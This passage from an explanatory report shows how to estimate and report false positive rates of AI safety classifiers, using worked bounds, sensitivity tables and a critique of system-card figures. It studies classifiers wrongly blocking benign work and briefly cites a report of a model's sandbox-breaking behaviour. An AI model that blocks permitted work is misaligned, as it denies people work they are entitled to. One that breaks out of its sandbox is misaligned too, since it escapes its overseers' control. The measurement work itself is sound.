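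The plan should also specify whether the result will be published. Half of the products in Virus Bulletin's test took part privately, and their results remain unpublished. If vendors that expect to do badly choose the private option, the published results will make spam filters look better than they are. An AI developer could create the same bias by commissioning three audits and publishing only the best one, unless each auditor has the right to publish from the start.

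## Combining the evidence into one reported rate

Most developers can't measure all of their traffic the same way. Reviewers may be free to read consumers' flagged requests, while for zero-retention customers the developer has only a count of flags. It can still work out a single FPR for the whole service:

1. Split the traffic by what the developer can observe, so that each request falls in exactly one part.
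2. Estimate the FPR in each part with the best method available there.
3. Where there is no estimate, work out the lowest and highest rates that the data allow.
4. Multiply each result by that part's share of requests, and add them up.

Suppose a service handles 3,333,333 requests in four weeks. Consumers send 2,000,000 of them, or 60%, and the classifier flags 1,000 of those, or 0.05%. Reviewers read a random 400 of the flagged requests and find 320 benign, so the consumer FPR is about 0.05% × 80%, or 0.04%. Zero-retention customers send the other 40% of requests. The classifier flags 1,600 of those, or 0.12%, and nobody has labelled any of them.

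Consumer traffic adds 0.6 × 0.04%, or 0.024%, to the overall false positive rate. The zero-retention flags add nothing if they were all correct, and 0.4 × 0.12%, or 0.048%, if they were all mistakes. The overall rate is therefore between 0.024% and 0.072%.

Then some zero-retention customers volunteer to label a random sample of their own flags, and find that 190 of 200 are benign. If the same share applies to all zero-retention flags, the FPR on that traffic is 0.12% × 95%, or 0.114%. The overall estimate is 0.024% + 0.4 × 0.114%, or 0.07%. Using the consumers' 80% instead would have given 0.062%.

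These sums divide the false positives by all requests rather than by benign requests, an approximation that works because nearly all requests are benign. If 1% of requests were harmful, the estimate would rise only from 0.0696% to 0.0703%. If 10% were harmful, it would rise to 0.077%, so a service that attracts a lot of misuse should use the full identity.

The developer needs a flag count from every part of the traffic, however small. Suppose 2% of requests go through another company's cloud, and that company doesn't share its counts. Without a flag rate to cap it, the FPR there could be anything up to 100%, which raises the top of the overall range from 0.072% to about 2.07%.

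Rates for several classifiers on the same traffic can't be added in this way, because one request can set off two of them. If a cybersecurity classifier wrongly flags 0.03% of benign requests and a biology classifier 0.02%, together they flag between 0.03% and 0.05%, provided that neither affects the other. But they may affect each other. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the combined safeguards refused more benign prompts than the separate results implied, so it is safer to count the whole system's final verdicts.

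### Whether the volunteers are typical

Companies annoyed by mistaken blocks have more reason to volunteer, and companies whose staff misuse the model have less. Both tendencies would make the volunteers' flags benign more often than other customers', so 0.07% is probably slightly too high. It can't be much too low, because the total would be only 0.072% even if every zero-retention flag were a mistake.

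The developer can compare volunteers with other customers on any data it has for both groups, such as flag rates, subjects and classifier scores. If the volunteers' flags are mostly about coding and the other customers' flags are mostly about biology, the developer should reweight by subject. Similar flag rates are reassuring but don't prove much, because one company's flags could be mostly mistakes and another's mostly attacks.

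A better design is to invite customers at random and report how many accept. Survey researchers also compare people who answered at once with people who needed reminders, on the theory that reluctant participants resemble those who never answer. If 97% of flags were benign among customers who accepted at once and 88% among those who needed reminders, the share may well be lower still among those who never took part.

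### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Statisticians call a result like 0.024% to 0.072% partial identification, meaning that the data limit the answer to a range and more of the same data would not reduce it to a point. The economist Charles Manski developed the approach in work such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). For a share, such as the share of flags that are benign, the bounds come from setting the unobserved part first to 0% and then to 100%.

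The volunteers' labels narrow the range even without assuming that volunteers are typical. Suppose 480 of the 1,600 zero-retention flags are theirs, and about 95% of those, or 456, are false positives. The consumers' flags include about 800 more. Anywhere from none to all of the other 1,120 zero-retention flags could be false positives, so the total is between 1,256 and 2,376, or 0.038% to 0.071% of requests.

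Neither extreme is likely. Sensitivity analysis explores the values in between by changing one assumption at a time and recalculating. An early example comes from the debate over smoking, when some scientists suggested that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, showed that for such a trait to fully explain a ninefold higher risk among smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

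The same approach works for the estimate of 0.07%:

| Assumption changed | From | To | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.070% |
| Benign share of the other customers' flags | 95% | 70% | 0.061% |
| Benign share of the other customers' flags | 95% | 40% | 0.051% |
| Benign share of consumer flags, if reviewers were too lenient | 80% | 75% | 0.068% |
| Share of all requests that are harmful | 0% | 1% | 0.070% |

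The other customers' flags matter most, so the developer should look for more labels there. The developer can also do the calculation backwards, as Cornfield did. For the overall FPR to be below 0.05%, no more than 37% of the other customers' flags could be benign, compared with 95% of the volunteers'. To claim a rate that low, the developer would have to explain why the two percentages differ so much.

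Changing one assumption at a time can miss the combined effect of errors that occur together. For example, if reviewers and customers' staff both interpret the policy too leniently, the 70% and 75% in the table might both be right, in which case the overall FPR would be 0.060%.

### Sampling error and bias

The estimate of 0.07% has sampling error because people labelled only 600 of the 2,600 flags. The 95% interval is about 0.068% to 0.071%. More labels would narrow it, but they would not remove the bias that arises if volunteers differ from other customers. Even if the volunteers labelled all 480 of their flags, the other 1,120 would be as unknown as before.

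A developer should therefore publish two ranges. The first covers only sampling error. The second assumes nothing about the other customers' flags, and it runs from about 0.036% to 0.073% after including sampling error at both ends. Publishing only the first would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

Bias also makes it risky to average estimates. The usual method weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which is sensible only if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose the developer also tests the classifier on a million benign WildChat conversations and gets 200 flags, an FPR of 0.02%. Averaging this with the volunteers' 0.114% gives about 0.055% for zero-retention customers, with a margin of error of only 0.002 percentage points. That interval contains neither estimate, and there is no reason to think the true rate lies between them. The developer should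 use the volunteers' figure, which at least comes from the right kind of customer, and find out why the WildChat figure is so much lower.

### When two estimates disagree

Two estimates that differ tenfold usually measure different things. The developer should check the unit, the policy, the population and the date, in that order. The unit comes first because converting it takes only arithmetic and can change the size of the gap left to explain.

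*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous and undated test, gives a real example. The tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120, and the test reports an FPR of 36%. That is at least seven times Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions. (Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same software, so the software didn't cause the blocks.)

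The test ran each question in its own session, so its rate is the same per session and per request. Anthropic's sessions probably contained several requests. If they contained ten each and flags didn't cluster, 5% of sessions would be about 0.5% of requests, and the gap between the test's rate and Anthropic's would grow from sevenfold to seventyfold.

**Policy.** Of the 43 blocks, 11 were on virology questions, which Anthropic blocks deliberately because the subject is dual-use. Excluding virology leaves 32 blocks out of 105 questions, or 30%, which hardly narrows the gap. Excluding every deliberate block would narrow it much more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

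The classifiers blocked 43 of the 60 questions (72%) on biology, chemistry, medicine or virology, and none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. If the first four subjects made up 0.7% of real requests, the classifiers would block about 0.5% of traffic. This difference in subject mix would be enough to explain the whole gap, even if the gap is seventyfold. The result for the other subjects is weak evidence, though, because by the rule of three, zero blocks in 60 questions is consistent with an FPR of up to 5%.

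The high block rate on school biology suggests that the test took place before August, when Anthropic cut biology-related switches by about 85%. A month later, the same questions might have produced only a seventh as many blocks, and each result would have been accurate for its date.

If a gap remains after all four checks, the developer can apply both methods to the same 200 requests and read the ones where the methods disagree. Until it finds the cause, it should publish both estimates.

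### What recent system cards supply

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes the test on defensive security work described earlier, but it gives the block rates in a chart, not in the text. A second test covers searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic took that sample from traffic its monitoring probes had flagged, so the block rates are probably higher than for vulnerability searches in general.

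The card also reports how often Fable 5.1 itself refuses benign prompts. It refused 0% through the API and 0.34% (±0.06 percentage points) on Claude.ai, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Readers could easily mistake these figures for classifier error rates, but Anthropic ran the test without the production classifiers. Repeating it with the classifiers on would give users a much better idea of how often they will be blocked.

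*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's early results for Fable 5.2 across Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. Compared with Fable 5.1, blocks fell by about 55% overall, by 60% in cybersecurity and by 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

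An outsider can combine such changes to estimate a rough upper limit on the share of sessions with blocks. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. Cybersecurity interventions then fell by roughly 60% with Fable 5.1, at least for some users, according to Axios. Another 60% fall with Fable 5.2 leaves 16% of the original level. Biology blocks fell by 85% and then 40%, which leaves 9%. If the number of affected sessions fell in proportion, fewer than 0.8% of Fable 5.2 sessions would contain a block in either subject. The starting level is the least reliable part of this estimate, because Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier three weeks after launch. If that doubled the share of sessions with blocks, the upper limit would be 1.6%.

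*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR for a system at Anthropic that monitors conversations. After each reply, the model judges whether the conversation was harmful. On Fable 5, at an FPR of 1%, these judgements flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. The detection rate is therefore measured against another model's judgements. If the FPR is too, a harmless conversation that both systems flag counts as a correct detection, not a false positive.

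OpenAI's publications report other measures. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores for an open safety classifier, including 79.3% for the larger version on ToxicChat. An F1 score doesn't determine the FPR. On a test set where 7% of items are harmful, a classifier could score 80% either by missing a third of the harmful items and flagging no benign ones, or by catching every harmful item and wrongly flagging 3.8% of the benign ones. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has improved at avoiding unnecessary refusals, tested partly on challenging requests from production. Like Anthropic's table, this concerns the model's own behaviour.

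### What to report

An FPR is useful to other people only if they can tell what it measures. The table lists nine items that a developer should publish with the rate, with entries for the worked example (using invented dates) and for Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 on defensive security work.

| Item | Worked example | Fable 5.1 test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Policy of 1 September, with deliberate blocks counted as errors | The benign tier of Anthropic's published cybersecurity framework |
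| Unit | Requests, without automatic retries | Sessions for the labels, "tasks" and "traffic" for the blocks |
| Population | All requests, 40% of them from zero-retention customers | Cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Dates | 1 to 28 September | Card dated 1 September 2026, no dates for the traffic |
| Classifier version | Version number and thresholds | The safeguards released with Fable 5.1 |
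| Labelling method | Reviewers for 400 flags, volunteers' staff for 200 | A language model |
| Interval | 0.068% to 0.071% for sampling error, 0.036% to 0.073% with no assumption about the other customers | None in the text |
| Worst-affected groups | Zero-retention customers, at 0.114% | Covers only defensive security work |
| Trigger for a new estimate | Any of the changes described below | None given |

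Cunningham and colleagues give the dates and classifier design behind their 0.05% figure, but no labels showing which flags were correct. In its estimate for the AI development restriction, quoted by Willison, Anthropic states how concentrated the effect would be, which developers rarely do.

Finding the worst-affected groups takes larger samples than estimating the average. In the MMLU test, the classifiers blocked all 15 questions on school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, and the tester concluded that they were stricter on school biology. If the two rates were equal, a gap that large would still occur about one time in ten. A developer that picks the worst of 50 small groups will often pick one whose measured rate is high by chance, so it should confirm the result on new requests before publishing it.

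The developer should decide what will trigger a new estimate before publishing the first one. A new classifier, threshold or policy should always trigger one. So should a change of more than a quarter in any part's flag rate, which is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 flags a month, unless the flags cluster heavily. The developer should also set a trigger for changes in the mix of customers. If zero-retention customers grew from 40% to 50% of requests, the overall FPR would rise from 0.070% to 0.077%, even if neither group's rate changed.

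Readers also need to know when a published rate stops applying. The dated change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists clarifications made to the alignment section six days after publication. With a similar log for classifiers, a customer could see that a rate from June describes a filter the developer replaced in August.
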